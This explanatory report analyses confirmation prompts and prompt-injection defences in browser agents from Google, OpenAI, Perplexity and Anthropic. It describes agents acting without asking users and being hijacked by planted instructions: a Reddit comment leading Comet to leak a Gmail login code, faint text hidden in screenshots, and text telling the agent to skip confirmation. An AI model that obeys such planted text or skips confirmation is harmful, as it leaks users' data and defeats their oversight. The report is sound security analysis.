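Google's interface can attach a `safety_decision` to a proposed action, such as a click. The decision comes from what Google calls an internal safety system. It can allow the action, block it or require the user's confirmation, and it includes an explanation. If the user agrees, the developer's software performs the action and reports back with a `safety_acknowledgement` field.

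Google's current models apply seven policies:

| Policy | Examples of what it covers |
|---|---|
| Financial transactions | Payments, retail checkout, regulated goods |
| Sensitive data modification | Health, financial and government records |
| Communication | Emails, chat messages and drafts |
| Account creation | Registering on a website |
| Data modification | Changing, sharing or deleting files |
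| Consent management | Cookie banners and privacy prompts |
| Legal terms | Terms of service and contracts |

Developers can disable some of these policies. Google's example turns off the data modification policy for an agent that archives old logs, where asking about each file would serve no purpose. Google added a warning in June 2026 that the model may still require confirmation when a policy is disabled, according to *Gemini Docs* (2026), Tech Dev Notes' log of changes to the documentation.

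Injection detection, by contrast, is off unless the developer turns it on. When it finds hidden instructions in a screenshot, it blocks execution, and nobody can overrule it. A false alarm would therefore stop an unattended job. If Google's detector raised false alarms as often as Operator's monitor did, on about one harmless screen in 300, they would stop a nightly job of 200 screens on about half of all nights. Google gives no reason for the default, but a developer could reasonably hesitate to turn detection on because of these interruptions.

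Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) also make confirmation a contractual duty. They make the developer "solely responsible" for what the agent does and state, "You will not automatically bypass any requests for human confirmation." The sample code in Google's May 2026 documentation kept prompting the user until someone typed yes or no. The current sample has a comment about prompting the user, but the code under it, presumably a placeholder, only prints the explanation and returns "CONTINUE". A developer who copied this sample unchanged would violate Google's terms.

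Google also suggests instructions that developers can give the model, telling it to fill in a whole form and ask for confirmation just before the final click, as Operator did. Under OpenAI's newer rule, the agent would ask earlier, before typing a home address, unless the user had already approved that use.

### One order through three interfaces

Suppose a developer has built a shopping assistant. A user has asked it for a kettle under $40, it has put a $36 one in the cart, and its next step is to click "Place order".

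With Anthropic's tool, Claude may ask the user for confirmation in text. If it doesn't, the developer's software receives a left-click command with two screen coordinates, and nothing in Anthropic's sample responses marks such a click as important. A developer who wants reliable confirmation has to identify what is at those coordinates, for instance by reading the button's label from the page, or require approval for every click on a checkout page.

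OpenAI's March 2025 interface also returned a click with coordinates. The list of pending checks was empty if the screenshot contained no apparent malicious instructions, the shop was relevant to the request, and OpenAI did not treat it as a sensitive site. Software that paused only for pending checks would then have placed the order, unless the model had first output a request for confirmation.

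Google's interface should return a click that completes a retail checkout marked as requiring confirmation, since its policy on financial transactions covers such purchases. The software can then detect that it must ask the user without interpreting the page. But the safety system can presumably miss a purchase, just as Operator's model did. The explanation it supplies may also be a model's account of the page. In one of Google's examples, the explanation is written in the first person and describes a CAPTCHA that "I have encountered". A careful developer would also show the user the price and seller as they appear in the checkout form, much as Irshad and colleagues' system does.

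Google's API then requires the acknowledgement, but it checks only for the field, so software can fill it in without anyone approving the action. A developer posting on GitHub as anant-acog clicked "Yes" in the confirmation dialog of Google's own agent software and still got an error, apparently because the software had failed to pass the answer on to the API.

The timing of the acknowledgement further limits this enforcement, because OpenAI and Google both require it in the message that reports the result of the action. By then, the developer's software may already have clicked. The API can stop the task from continuing, but it cannot undo a purchase. Steel tells developers that a flagged call "won't take effect" until they acknowledge it, but this is true only if their software waits before acting.

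| | Anthropic | OpenAI, March 2025 | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the interface mark the order as needing confirmation? | No | Not because it is a purchase | Yes, if the safety system recognises it |
| What follows a suspected injection? | Claude checks where the instruction came from | The next action arrives with a pending check | The system blocks execution, if the developer has turned detection on |
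| What does the API insist on? | No acknowledgement | Acknowledgement of each pending check | Acknowledgement of each required confirmation |
| Who has to show the question to the user? | The developer | The developer | The developer |

### Who should be responsible for asking

It makes sense to leave much of this to developers. A developer who tests a shop's website with fake credit cards doesn't need the agent to ask for confirmation before each order. Developers also know what the buttons in their own applications do, so they can write fixed rules that planted text can't override. The few lines of code in OpenAI's parcel sample are the strictest control in any of these examples.

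If the developer leaves out the confirmation question, the user bears the consequences. Users have usually not read the provider's documentation, and they cannot tell whether an assistant found nothing to confirm or acknowledged a warning on their behalf. Anthropic tells developers to inform users of the risks and get their consent before enabling computer use, but general consent at the start does not inform them about a particular order.

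Google's contractual ban addresses automatic acknowledgement most directly, but a provider that sees only the acknowledgements will struggle to enforce it. The provider could look for answers that always arrive faster than anyone could read the question. In its system card for Operator, OpenAI more broadly prohibits users from bypassing protective measures in its services, which might cover automatic acknowledgement. Neither rule gives an unattended agent an honest way to answer a required confirmation, so the agent has to stop and leave the order for someone to approve in the morning. Google Cloud's *Computer Use model and tool* lets the developer decide whether the software sends the model some other feedback or ends the session after a refusal or a block.

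## ChatGPT agent, July 2025

On 17 July 2025 OpenAI added ChatGPT agent to ChatGPT. It combined Operator with deep research, an earlier ChatGPT feature that reads many web pages and writes a report on them. It was available to Plus and Team subscribers as well as Pro. OpenAI acknowledged in *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) that the larger audience and added tools made the overall risk higher than Operator's, despite stronger controls. OpenAI later reused the agent in its Atlas browser. By September 2026 it had withdrawn the original product, and its help page, *ChatGPT agent*, directed users to ChatGPT Work.

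### What a planted instruction could now reach

Operator worked through a browser that it saw as screenshots. ChatGPT agent kept this visual browser and added three main tools:

- **A text browser**, which gives the model a page's text and suits long reading.
- **A terminal**, where the agent types commands and runs code.
- **Connectors**, which link ChatGPT to services such as Gmail, Google Drive and GitHub, so that the agent can look things up in a user's mail or files.

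The agent moved between these tools within one task. It could download a file in a browser, process it in the terminal and view the result in the browser.

The connectors probably mattered most for prompt injection. An attacker could reach a user's mail through Operator only if the user had logged in to the mail site in Operator's browser. Operator then had to open the inbox on screen, where watch mode applied. With a Gmail connector, ChatGPT agent could read the same mail without visiting the site.

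OpenAI's help page gives the example of a user who asks the agent to check their calendar and recent emails and find a restaurant for a group dinner. On a web page, the agent comes across a malicious comment with instructions to fetch a password reset code from Gmail and send it to the attacker's site. Because the user has asked the agent to read email, opening the inbox looks like part of the task. The loss could go beyond one email, because a reset code may let the attacker into another account.

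At launch, connectors were read-only. To send an email or change a file, the agent had to use the website in its browser, after the user had taken over to log in. This kept a hijacked agent from sending mail through the connector, but the attack in OpenAI's example doesn't require that, because the agent can read the code through the connector and send it to the attacker through the browser.

### Safeguards at launch

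OpenAI trained the agent to ask before finalising actions that affect the outside world, as it had done with Operator. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) treats a failure to ask as a risk in its own right and lists two safeguards against it, confirmations and watch mode. Of the two, only watch mode can help when the agent fails to ask, because that failure is itself a missing confirmation.

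Watch mode came on when the agent used the visual browser in a sensitive context, such as a logged-in email or bank account, and stayed on for the rest of the task. OpenAI had described Operator's watch mode as a rule for certain websites. Keeping it on afterwards makes sense, because the model still has what it read in an inbox when it moves to another site and could leak it there. It also requires more patience from the user. The June 2026 version of the same help page gives 5 to 30 minutes as the usual task length, so a user whose agent opened webmail in the first minute might have to keep watching for half an hour.

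OpenAI describes this rule only for the visual browser, not for mail that arrives through a connector. If watch mode didn't apply to connectors, users who connected Gmail supervised the agent less closely than those who logged in to Gmail by takeover, even though the emails were the same.

Other safeguards did not depend on the model recognising anything. OpenAI restricted the terminal to GET requests, which ask a server for a page or file, and allowed these only for images and certain datasets, such as official government ones. Allowing only GET requests would not be enough to prevent leaks, since the requested address can contain private data. How much the limit on content helped depends on which servers the images could come from, which OpenAI doesn't specify. The rule also covered only the terminal, so data could still leak through the browsers.

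OpenAI also switched off ChatGPT's memory, which carries information about a user from one chat to the next, so an attacker couldn't trick the agent into revealing that information. For the same reason, OpenAI advised users to disable any connectors that a task didn't need. The task in the restaurant example, however, still requires access to the user's calendar and mail. OpenAI said it might later revisit the memory setting, the terminal limits and watch mode.

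Several automated monitors and filters also checked for prompt injections. OpenAI had published a detection rate for Operator's injection monitor but did not publish any for these.

Users could schedule a finished task to repeat daily, weekly or monthly. If a scheduled task reaches a payment when nobody is at the screen, the agent should stop and wait. A scheduled task therefore runs without interruption only if the agent sees nothing to ask about. A prompt injection that caused a leak without triggering a question would not interrupt the task either, and the user might not look at the conversation until much later.

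### How often the agent asked

ChatGPT agent asked for confirmation in 91.0% of the cases that required it. OpenAI calls this an underestimate because a large fraction of the recorded failures were false negatives, presumably cases where the agent behaved correctly but the test marked it as failing to ask. OpenAI gives no corrected figure, but if half of the recorded failures were such errors, the true rate would be 95.5%.

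OpenAI reports the two Operator models alongside, and their figures differ from the ones it had published before:

| Model | Recall as first published | Recall in the July 2025 card |
|---|---|---|
| Operator, January version | 92% | 90.8% |
| Operator, o3 version | 94% | 92.1% |
| ChatGPT agent | None | 91.0% |

The older models are unlikely to have become worse at the same test, so the measurement had probably changed. OpenAI may have used different tasks, a stricter grader or later versions of the models. In its 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI says that it takes figures for earlier models from their latest versions and that evaluations vary somewhat. It did not say this in July 2025, so this is only a possible explanation.

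Chance could also account for the shift. OpenAI used 607 tasks in the original test. At 92% recall, the standard error on that many independent tasks is

√(0.92 × 0.08 / 607) ≈ 0.011,

or 1.1 percentage points. The difference between two separate runs of that size would have a standard error of about 1.6 points, and the two models dropped by 1.2 and 1.9. If OpenAI reused the same tasks, the noise would be smaller.

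Whatever the cause, the fair comparison is between figures from the same card. ChatGPT agent's 91.0% is three points below the 94% from May, but most of that gap disappears when both models' results come from July. In the July figures, the three models are within 1.3 points of one another, and if the grading problem affected all three, their order is uncertain. Nearly six months of work on the product had not visibly raised overall recall.

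The results for what OpenAI calls critical actions look much better:

| Critical action | Confirmation recall |
|---|---|
| Completing financial transactions | 100.0% |
| Editing permissions, for example on shared documents | 100.0% |
| Sending high-stakes communications | 99.9% |

A score that rounds to 99.9% implies about 670 trials or more, because it includes at least one miss, and one miss in fewer trials would give a lower score. That is more than the whole January test, so OpenAI had either written many more cases or run each one several times. If it ran as many trials for payments, a perfect score would put the true miss rate below about 0.5% for purchases like those in the test, which is much stronger evidence than a perfect score on a few dozen trials.

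It makes sense to concentrate on these actions. A payment without a question can cost a user real money, while an unrequested edit to a calendar entry is usually easy to put right. But high recall on critical actions also means that the misses are concentrated elsewhere. Suppose a third of the cases in the overall test were critical and the agent asked in all of them. Recall on the rest would then be

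(0.91 − 0.33) / 0.67 ≈ 0.87,

so the agent would have skipped roughly one question in seven, before any correction for grading errors. The share of one third is a guess, as OpenAI doesn't say how the two tests overlap.

Actions that involve no payment, message or change of permissions can still do serious harm. They accounted for three of the five severe mistakes in OpenAI's January trial: two bulk removals of email labels and a misdated medication reminder. OpenAI also doesn't define a "high-stakes" communication. An email to a landlord may matter a great deal to the tenant but look routine to whoever wrote the test.

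ChatGPT agent's first safeguard for tasks such as transfers between accounts was to refuse them. It refused 89% of high-stakes financial tasks, compared with 92% for the January version of Operator and 98% for the o3 version. Its perfect recall in asking for confirmation before payments doesn't make up for the lower refusal rate when the user requested the transfer, because the user will approve it.

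OpenAI also manually tested the agent on eight tasks with a high risk of accidentally sharing sensitive data, and it passed all eight. An agent that failed 30% of such tasks would still pass all eight about 6% of the time, so this test would detect only a frequent problem.

### Resistance to planted instructions

OpenAI tested separately whether the model ignored instructions planted in web pages. The figures give the share of cases in which it did:

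| Test | ChatGPT agent | Operator, o3 version | Operator, January version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant instructions, text browser | 99.5% | None | None |
| Irrelevant instructions, visual browser | 95% | 89% | 82% |
| Leaking data already in the conversation, visual browser | 78% | 80% | 75% |
| Fetching data and then leaking it, visual browser | 67% | 75% | 58% |

The 99.5% figure comes from synthetic examples, including some attempts to extract data. OpenAI based the 95% test on scenarios that human testers found. The failure rate in that test is ten times as high, which could mean that people write better attacks. The tests also used different browsers, which may explain some of the gap.

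The new agent was better than the o3 version of Operator at ignoring irrelevant instructions in the visual browser, where failures fell from 11% to 5%. It was no better at protecting data. When the data was already in the conversation, it failed in 22% of cases, compared with 20% for the o3 version. When it had to retrieve the data first, it failed in 33%, compared with 25%. OpenAI doesn't publish the number of cases. With 100 in each test, the eight-point gap could easily be chance, and the two-point gap would not be evidence of a difference.

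The 33% figure is still surprising, because an attack with more steps has more chances to fail. One possible reason is that users routinely ask the agent to fetch information, so a planted request to look something up doesn't stand out. The scenarios in the two tests may also have differed in difficulty.

As with Operator's injection scenarios, these percentages don't measure the chance that a random hostile page succeeds. The tests also covered only the model, so a monitor, watch mode or an alert user might have stopped some of the attacks that succeeded.

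The tests may also make the agent look safer than it was. OpenAI wrote that injections could do more damage than before because the agent had more tools available at once. But both leak tests used the visual browser, which the agent inherited from Operator. Operator had no connectors, so the comparison with it presumably involved data from websites. OpenAI published no separate figure for leaks of mail or files that the agent had read through a connector.

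### Why the two results cannot be multiplied

The model follows a third of the attacks that fetch and leak data, and it fails to ask for confirmation in 9% of cases. Someone reading the card might multiply these rates and estimate that only about 3% of such attacks (0.33 × 0.09) would get through without the model asking. For payments, where recall is 100%, the same calculation would give zero.

OpenAI lists confirmations among its defences against prompt injections, and for evidence it refers readers to the recall figures it reports under the heading "Agent makes a mistake". It doesn't mention any planted instructions in the tests that produced those figures. The figures would apply to attacks only if recall were the same during an attack, and OpenAI doesn't claim to have measured that.

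A fuller calculation needs four quantities. Let f be the share of attacks that the model follows. Let r be the share of those attacks that include a step requiring confirmation, a the share of those steps at which the agent still asks, and u the share of questions to which the user says no. The share of attacks that succeed, leaving out monitors and watch mode, is then

h = f × (1 − r × a × u).

The 3% assumes that r and u are both 1, meaning that every attack reaches a step that requires confirmation and every user refuses. If only half the attacks reach such a step and users refuse four times out of five, then with f = 0.33 and a = 0.91, h is about 21%. Raising recall to 100% only reduces this to 20%. These values of r and u are invented, but they show how little recall matters if many leaks never reach a step that requires confirmation. For example, the agent could leak the reset code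 in OpenAI's example through a web address while appearing to open another restaurant page.

Recall itself may also fall during an attack, because the planted text reaches the same model that decides whether to ask.

Even f is uncertain, because OpenAI doesn't say how it scored a model that started to follow a planted instruction and then paused to ask the user. If OpenAI counted this as resisting the attack, the 67% already includes confirmations, and multiplying by recall would count them twice.

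### Tests closer to real use

Liao and colleagues measured how attack success depends on the user's response, though for Operator and not for ChatGPT agent. Their 7.6% attack success rate assumes that a person stops the task whenever the injection detector triggers or the agent asks about the harmful step. When they repeated the test with a simulated user who approves everything, the rate rose to 30.9%. Operator was the safest agent in their comparison, but most of that protection depended on the user paying attention.

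Liao and colleagues also ran 50 of their most successful attacks from the beginning of the task. The detector stopped 30, a confirmation stopped three, and five succeeded. In the other 12, the agent ignored the injection, never reached it or failed to carry it out. The detector often acted first, so confirmations had few chances to help, but the agent asked in only three of the eight cases where asking could have made the difference. Eight cases are too few to estimate a rate, and these attacks were chosen because they had worked well. Even so, if an agent asked 92% of the time, the chance of it asking in three or fewer of eight cases would be less than one in a thousand. Many of the planted goals, such as deleting files, were also things that Operator was supposed to ask about.

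Newer models may resist browser attacks better. In *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026), none of the 140 multi-step browser attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 succeeded, though the same models were still vulnerable when used as coding agents.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested ChatGPT agent as a whole product in July 2025. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws. It first thought that OpenAI's other protections made them useless to an attacker, but then combined them with a hijacking of the agent in an attack that worked about half the time. An attacker could have remotely controlled the computer systems available to the agent in that session and impersonated the user on other websites where the user was logged in.

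OpenAI doesn't say whether any confirmation appeared during these attacks. But an attacker who controls the session can act on a website without going through the model, which bypasses its confirmation requests. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the report.

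## Perplexity Comet, from July 2025

Comet is a web browser with a built-in AI assistant, made by the AI search company Perplexity. Perplexity released it on 9 July 2025 to subscribers to its $200-a-month Max plan and some people on a waiting list. On 2 October the company made it free for everyone, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. An Android version followed in November, according to Bloomberg Government's *Perplexity Debuts AI Browser on Mobile, Extending Google Rivalry* (2025).

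Operator and ChatGPT agent browsed on OpenAI's servers, where users had to log in separately. Comet's assistant sits in a sidebar of the user's own browser and can use the accounts the user is already logged in to there. It can read the open page and the browsing history, and it can operate the browser. Comet keeps passwords on the user's device and does not send them to Perplexity's servers, according to TechSpot. The assistant doesn't need a password, however, to act in an account that is already logged in, such as Gmail.

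Users can also connect their mail and calendar to Perplexity directly and revoke that access later. Even if they decline the connection, the assistant can still reach their mailbox by opening the mail site in a tab.

### What Comet asked about at first

Most of the evidence on confirmations in Comet's first months comes from outside Perplexity. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 agents as they stood at the end of 2025. It contrasts Comet, which "proceeds autonomously once initiated", with ChatGPT agent, which asks for approval at checkout.

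The AI Agent Index's *Comet* entry is more cautious. Its annotators had not seen Comet ask for approval, so they could not tell whether it belonged at level 4 of their autonomy scale, where the user approves some of the agent's steps, or at level 5, the highest, where the user only watches. They tried some products but ran no systematic tests, so they could have missed a confirmation that appears only at a login or a payment.

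TechRadar's November report *Perplexity upgrades Comet to multitask across your tabs* presented asking permission before acting in the browser as new, which also suggests that Comet had not regularly done so before. Users could follow the assistant's actions in the sidebar and stop it at any time, but that only helps if they are watching and react quickly enough.

### Brave's disclosure

Brave, which makes a competing browser, was developing an agent for its assistant, Leo. Its security team found a flaw in Comet while examining existing products for comparison. *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib, describes a demonstration in which a user asked Comet to summarise a Reddit discussion where one comment contained hidden instructions. Comet's assistant followed the instructions, using the user's Perplexity and Gmail accounts to collect an email address and a one-time login code.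 It sent both to the attacker, who could then have taken over the Perplexity account. The user did nothing after requesting the summary, and the assistant did not stop to ask for confirmation.

Operator's January 2025 rule would have required confirmation here, because the assistant passed on the data by posting a message. The leaks that Rehberger demonstrated on Operator involved no step that the rule covered. The assistant would have asked for confirmation after reading the mail but before the attacker had received anything. The question would also have been easy to answer, because a user who has asked for a summary has no reason to expect the assistant to post anything, whereas a user who is buying something expects to be asked to confirm the purchase.

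Brave reported the flaw on 25 July 2025. Perplexity acknowledged it two days later and made a first fix, but Brave retested on 28 July and found the fix incomplete. On 11 August Brave gave a week's notice that it would publish. Its last test before publication, on 13 August, suggested that Perplexity had fixed the flaw, and Brave published on 20 August. Brave then tested further and found that Perplexity still had not fully stopped this kind of attack, so it reported the problem again.

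Perplexity's head of communications said, "This vulnerability is fixed," and added that the company had worked directly with Brave to find and repair it. The two accounts may be compatible, since Perplexity could have blocked the attack Brave first reported while a variant still worked.

### The audit before launch

Perplexity had seen this type of attack before it released Comet. It had hired the security company Trail of Bits to test the browser in April 2025. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes five working attacks. In each, the user asked the assistant to summarise a page the attacker controlled, and the assistant sent the user's Gmail messages to the attacker's server.

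The planted texts imitated security checks, instructions for summarising, system messages or messages from the user. One fake user message told the assistant that it had permission to share personal data with the attacker's site. Such imitation is a problem for any confirmation given in conversation, because if the model has to judge whether the user has typed "yes", a page can try to supply the "yes" itself. Using a button outside the page and having software record the click avoids this.

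The results also depended on details as small as spelling. One of the texts contained accidental mistakes, and when the testers corrected them, the assistant recognised the message as fraudulent and ignored it. A developer who had tested only the corrected version would have concluded that Comet resisted the attack.

Kyle Polley, Perplexity's security lead, credits Trail of Bits with helping the company "identify and close these gaps before launch". Three months after the audit, though, Brave also used a request for a summary to get private data out of Gmail. Perplexity had probably blocked the specific attacks in the audit but not similar ones. Buyers could not have taken the audit into account before February 2026, when Trail of Bits published it. Staufer and colleagues, whose index covers the period to the end of 2025, list no third-party testing for Comet.

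### Brave's recommendations and Willison's objection

Chaikin and Sahib proposed four changes that could have prevented the attack on Comet. The browser should separate the user's instructions from the page's contents when it sends both to the model, and always treat the contents as untrusted. An independent check should compare each action the model proposes with what the user asked for. The user should have to approve any action that affects security or privacy, regardless of what the agent has already planned. For example, the agent should always ask for confirmation right before it sends an email. The browser should also keep agentic browsing separate from ordinary browsing, so that nobody starts it by accident, and give the agent as few permissions as possible.

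That last change would have been the simplest fix for the Reddit case. An assistant needs only the text of a page to summarise it. If the summary button had started an assistant that couldn't open other sites or post messages, the planted comment might have spoiled the summary, but it could not have made the assistant open Gmail. Separation helps less with tasks like the restaurant search in OpenAI's example, which need both the mailbox and the web.

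Willison (2025), in *Agentic Browser Security*, objected to the first recommendation, arguing that in nearly three years of attempts nobody had shown a convincing way to make a language model tell trusted instructions from untrusted content. He wrote that Brave's planned agent would face the same problem, and he strongly expected that no agentic browser extension could be safe. He later added that Sahib had confirmed knowing about CaMeL, a research design that limits how far untrusted text can influence an agent's actions. Willison considers CaMeL a credible approach.

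Chaikin and Sahib partly concede his point. They write that once a model has received both the user's request and the page, the browser must treat the model's output as potentially unsafe, however carefully the browser labelled the two. Their other recommendations don't depend on the model telling the request from the page, since code can hold back an email until someone clicks a button. But the code has to detect the harmful step. In one of the Trail of Bits attacks, the data left the browser as part of a web address, so a rule about sending emails would not have applied.

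### A link, a screenshot and a fake shop

A week after Brave published, the security company LayerX reported another way to get data out of Comet, by putting instructions in a link. According to the summary reproduced in Schneier (2025), *Prompt Injection in AI Browsers*, when a user clicked the link, Comet's assistant consulted its memory and the user's connected services, such as email and calendar, instead of searching the web. An attacker could receive the data that way without the user's password.

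According to PPC Land, Perplexity replied that it saw "no security impact" and marked the report "not applicable". That response is hard to understand if LayerX's demonstration worked as described. The case also shows a limit of Brave's first recommendation, because the instructions arrived where the user's own query normally goes. A browser that treated only page content as untrusted would have let them through. Comet could have shown the user the query from the link and asked whether to run it.

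On 1 October 2025 Brave reported a second problem to Perplexity, involving a Comet feature that lets users screenshot a page and ask about it. Chaikin and Sahib, in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, hid instructions in an image as faint text that a person would hardly notice, and Comet's assistant followed them. On 2 October, the day Comet became free for everyone, Brave announced that it would publish the finding, and it did so on 21 October. Its timeline lists no fix, and Willison, in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, found it unclear whether Perplexity had made one.

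Brave's post also covers Fellou, another AI browser. In that example, the planted text included an instruction not to ask the user for confirmation. An attacker loses nothing by adding such an instruction, and it can work in any agent that relies on the model to decide whether to ask for confirmation.

The security company ActiveFence also tested Comet that month. *Perplexing* (ActiveFence, 2025) reports that hidden instructions could make the assistant show users phishing links. Perplexity reassessed the report after ActiveFence published it and gave it a higher classification. A confirmation requirement would not have helped when the link appeared, because the assistant was only displaying an answer and the user would have been the one to click.

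An agent can also lose its user's money without any planted instructions. In August 2025 the security company Guardio tested AI browsers on online scams, including by having Comet make trial purchases in a fake shop. Guardio's published verdict was "they clicked, they paid, they failed". *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026), a paper on securing browser agents, cites the test. A confirmation before payment gives the user a chance to stop such a purchase, but the product and price it shows may be exactly what the user asked for. To recognise the fraud, the user needs to see who is selling, and preferably the shop's web address.

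On 22 October, a day after Brave's second post, Perplexity's security team wrote that malicious prompt injection "remains an unsolved problem across the industry".

### The controls of November 2025

Perplexity changed Comet's permissions twice in November. The first change came with an upgrade announced on 6 November, according to LatestLY. If the assistant judged that it could do a task better by clicking links, filling in forms or extracting data from a page, it would first ask the user for permission. The answer applied for the rest of the task, TechRadar reported. One approval could therefore cover dozens of clicks, including any that a planted instruction caused later.

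The second change made Comet ask permission for particular actions. On 14 November, in a post reproduced in LatestLY's *Perplexity Comet Update* (2025), Perplexity's chief executive Aravind Srinivas said that Comet would ask for permission to take on a task and to transact on the user's behalf. According to The Hans India's *Perplexity’s Comet Assistant Gets Major Upgrade With More Transparency, Control and Safety*, when someone typed a request, Comet could offer three choices: do it yourself, let the assistant do it once, or give it ongoing permission. The assistant would also pause and ask before high-risk steps, such as logging in to an account or making a purchase. A side panel showed its actions and reasoning as it worked.

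Comet thus asked users both for general permission to act and for confirmation of specific steps. In Brave's Reddit case, a request for permission to start browsing could have alerted the user, who had asked only for a summary. A user who had already given ongoing permission would not have seen that request. ICAI's *Perplexity Introduces Enhanced Controls and Safeguards for Comet Assistant* describes ongoing permission as letting the assistant act automatically whenever it detects an opportunity. Someone who chose this option to save time on shopping might not expect it to matter when they ask for a summary of a discussion.

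The pause at logins could also have helped, since the attack on the Perplexity account involved logging in. That would depend on whether the browser's code or the assistant's model recognises a login. Gmail would have opened without a pause because the user was already logged in.

Holguin (2025), in *Perplexity Comet introduces homepage privacy widget and local data controls*, reports that Perplexity also added a privacy settings panel in response to feedback about agentic browsing and prompt injection. Users could block the assistant from performing tasks on specific sites or switch off its web actions altogether, according to TestingCatalog's *Comet update centralizes data controls with Privacy Snapshot*. Blocking the mail site would have been a stronger defence against Brave's attack than any confirmation prompt, provided that the browser enforced the block itself. However, the assistant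 could then no longer help with mail on that site, and users would have to anticipate the danger.

By December, Comet seemed to ask for confirmation before more actions. Evoke Security (2025), a security vendor, wrote that Comet asked before sending emails, changing the calendar or placing an order, and that it notified users when it detected something suspicious. Brave had recommended in August that users be asked before an email is sent. All three actions change something outside the browser, which is also the criterion in Operator's rule. Evoke's examples do not include reading private mail or opening a web address, although an agent can leak data with those two steps alone. By comparison, Anthropic says Claude for Chrome asks before entering potentially sensitive information into a page, even on sites where the user has chosen "always allow".

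The AI Agent Index, which had a cut-off date of 31 December 2025, fits poorly with these reports because it lists Comet's approval requirements as "not applicable". The annotators may have used Comet before the November updates, or may never have reached a login or a purchase. Staufer and colleagues also found no published safety evaluation of Comet, so there was no figure to compare with OpenAI's confirmation recall for Operator. Perplexity had announced that Comet would ask before a purchase, but outsiders could not tell how often it did so.

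### Detection figures from 2026

Perplexity's research has dealt with recognising injections. In December 2025 the company released BrowseSafe, a benchmark and detector, and in October 2026 its researchers and colleagues at Purdue and Rutgers universities published a larger version, *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). They collected pages that a deployed browser agent, presumably Comet, had read between September 2025 and September 2026.

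The agent's own injection classifier had flagged about 603,000 pages in that time. Chen and colleagues added pages that matched simple text patterns and removed duplicates, which left roughly 1.09 million. A vote among three AI models then identified 58,036 pages containing instructions meant to redirect an agent. Even if the classifier had flagged all of these, they would make up about 11% of the distinct pages it flagged. Flagging too many pages can be reasonable when a classifier is used to collect examples or trigger further checks. But if Comet had shown users a warning for every flagged page, about nine in ten warnings would have been false.

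Chen and colleagues also tested how well various models distinguish attacked pages from clean copies. The table gives results for HTML pages. Half the test pages contained an injection, so the share of missed injections can be calculated from the published accuracy and false alarm rates.

| Detector | False alarms on clean pages | Injections missed |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard, Perplexity's small detector | 1.4% | About 2% |
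| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.0% | About 20% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 14.3% | About 3.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.0% | About 2.4% |

The general-purpose models either interrupt often or miss many injections. Perplexity's detector does better on both counts, though it had the advantage of training on pages from the same collection. Its false alarm rate rises from 1.4% to 7.4% when it receives the pages as simplified text instead of HTML. Even at the lower rate, a task that requires reading 20 such pages has about a 24% chance of at least one false alarm, if the alarms are independent. Ordinary pages may cause fewer false alarms, because the clean copies come from pages that had attracted an injection and often contain harmless instructions.

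A model that recognises an injection may still follow it. Chen and colleagues gave 15 models the same pages containing planted instructions twice, once to classify and once as part of a task. In 74% of the cases where a model followed the planted instruction, the same model had flagged the page when asked only to classify it. This supports running a separate check before the agent acts, even with the same model, rather than relying on the agent to notice mid-task that it should stop and ask.

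Chen and colleagues replayed 1,024 injections they had found on real websites, unchanged, against seven models, and between 0.5% and 4% succeeded. They then let an automated attacker revise each text up to 63 times in response to the model's behaviour. The success rate rose to 31% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5 and between 79% and 95% against the other five.

Attacks that aimed only to change the agent's answer succeeded more often than attacks that needed it to change something else, such as a file or a message. The first kind succeeded 41% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5 and 81% against GPT-5.5, compared with 8% and 29% for the second kind. About 70% of the tasks were of the first kind, so roughly nine in ten successful attacks on these two models changed only the answer. The test covered the models and not Comet as a product, but a confirmation before purchases or emails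 would not have come up in those cases. For example, if a planted review persuades the assistant to recommend the wrong kettle and the user buys it without the assistant's help, Comet takes no action that would require confirmation.

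## Claude for Chrome, August to December 2025

On 26 August 2025, six days after Brave published its attack on Comet, Anthropic released a browser agent, Claude for Chrome, to 1,000 subscribers to its Max plan. The extension, which Anthropic later renamed Claude in Chrome, added a side panel to Google's browser from which Claude could read pages, click and fill in forms. Like Comet's assistant, it worked in the accounts the user was already logged in to. *Claude in Chrome*, a threat analysis by the security research group Zenity Labs, points out that users had no setting to turn this off.

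Unlike Perplexity, Anthropic published attack success rates for its agent on the first day. *Piloting Claude in Chrome* gave the rates and described permissions as the first line of defence against prompt injection.

### Permissions at launch

Users could grant or revoke Claude's access to particular websites through site permissions. Claude was also supposed to ask for confirmation before actions Anthropic considered high-risk, such as publishing, purchasing and sharing personal data. The launch post refers to Anthropic's general principles for agents. Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* gives the example of an agent that notices a company is overspending on software subscriptions. The agent can find this out alone, but the company would probably want to approve any cancellations.

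Operator's January list of actions to confirm did not include sharing personal data, and the leaks that Rehberger demonstrated happened without a confirmation prompt. As written, Anthropic's rule covers such leaks, but it is harder for a model to apply than a rule about purchases. A purchase usually ends with a recognisable button, while a home address can leave the browser through a search box or a web link.

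Anthropic also blocked Claude from certain categories of website, including financial services, adult content and pirated content. On a blocked site, neither a lapse by the model nor a careless approval can do any damage. But the block only works on sites that Anthropic has identified, and the company admitted that it had probably missed some. It also left out webmail and ordinary shops, where an attacker might find password reset codes and stored cards. (Claude now asks for permission to open financial sites, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*.)

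Users could opt into an experimental autonomous mode, in which Claude worked with fewer interruptions but kept some safeguards for highly sensitive actions, which the launch post doesn't list. By December the equivalent mode was called "Act without asking", and Anthropic's help pages said that Claude should still ask before making purchases, permanently deleting data, or changing passwords and security settings. They added that Anthropic couldn't guarantee this "due to the nature of LLMs", which means these confirmations depended on the model's behavior.

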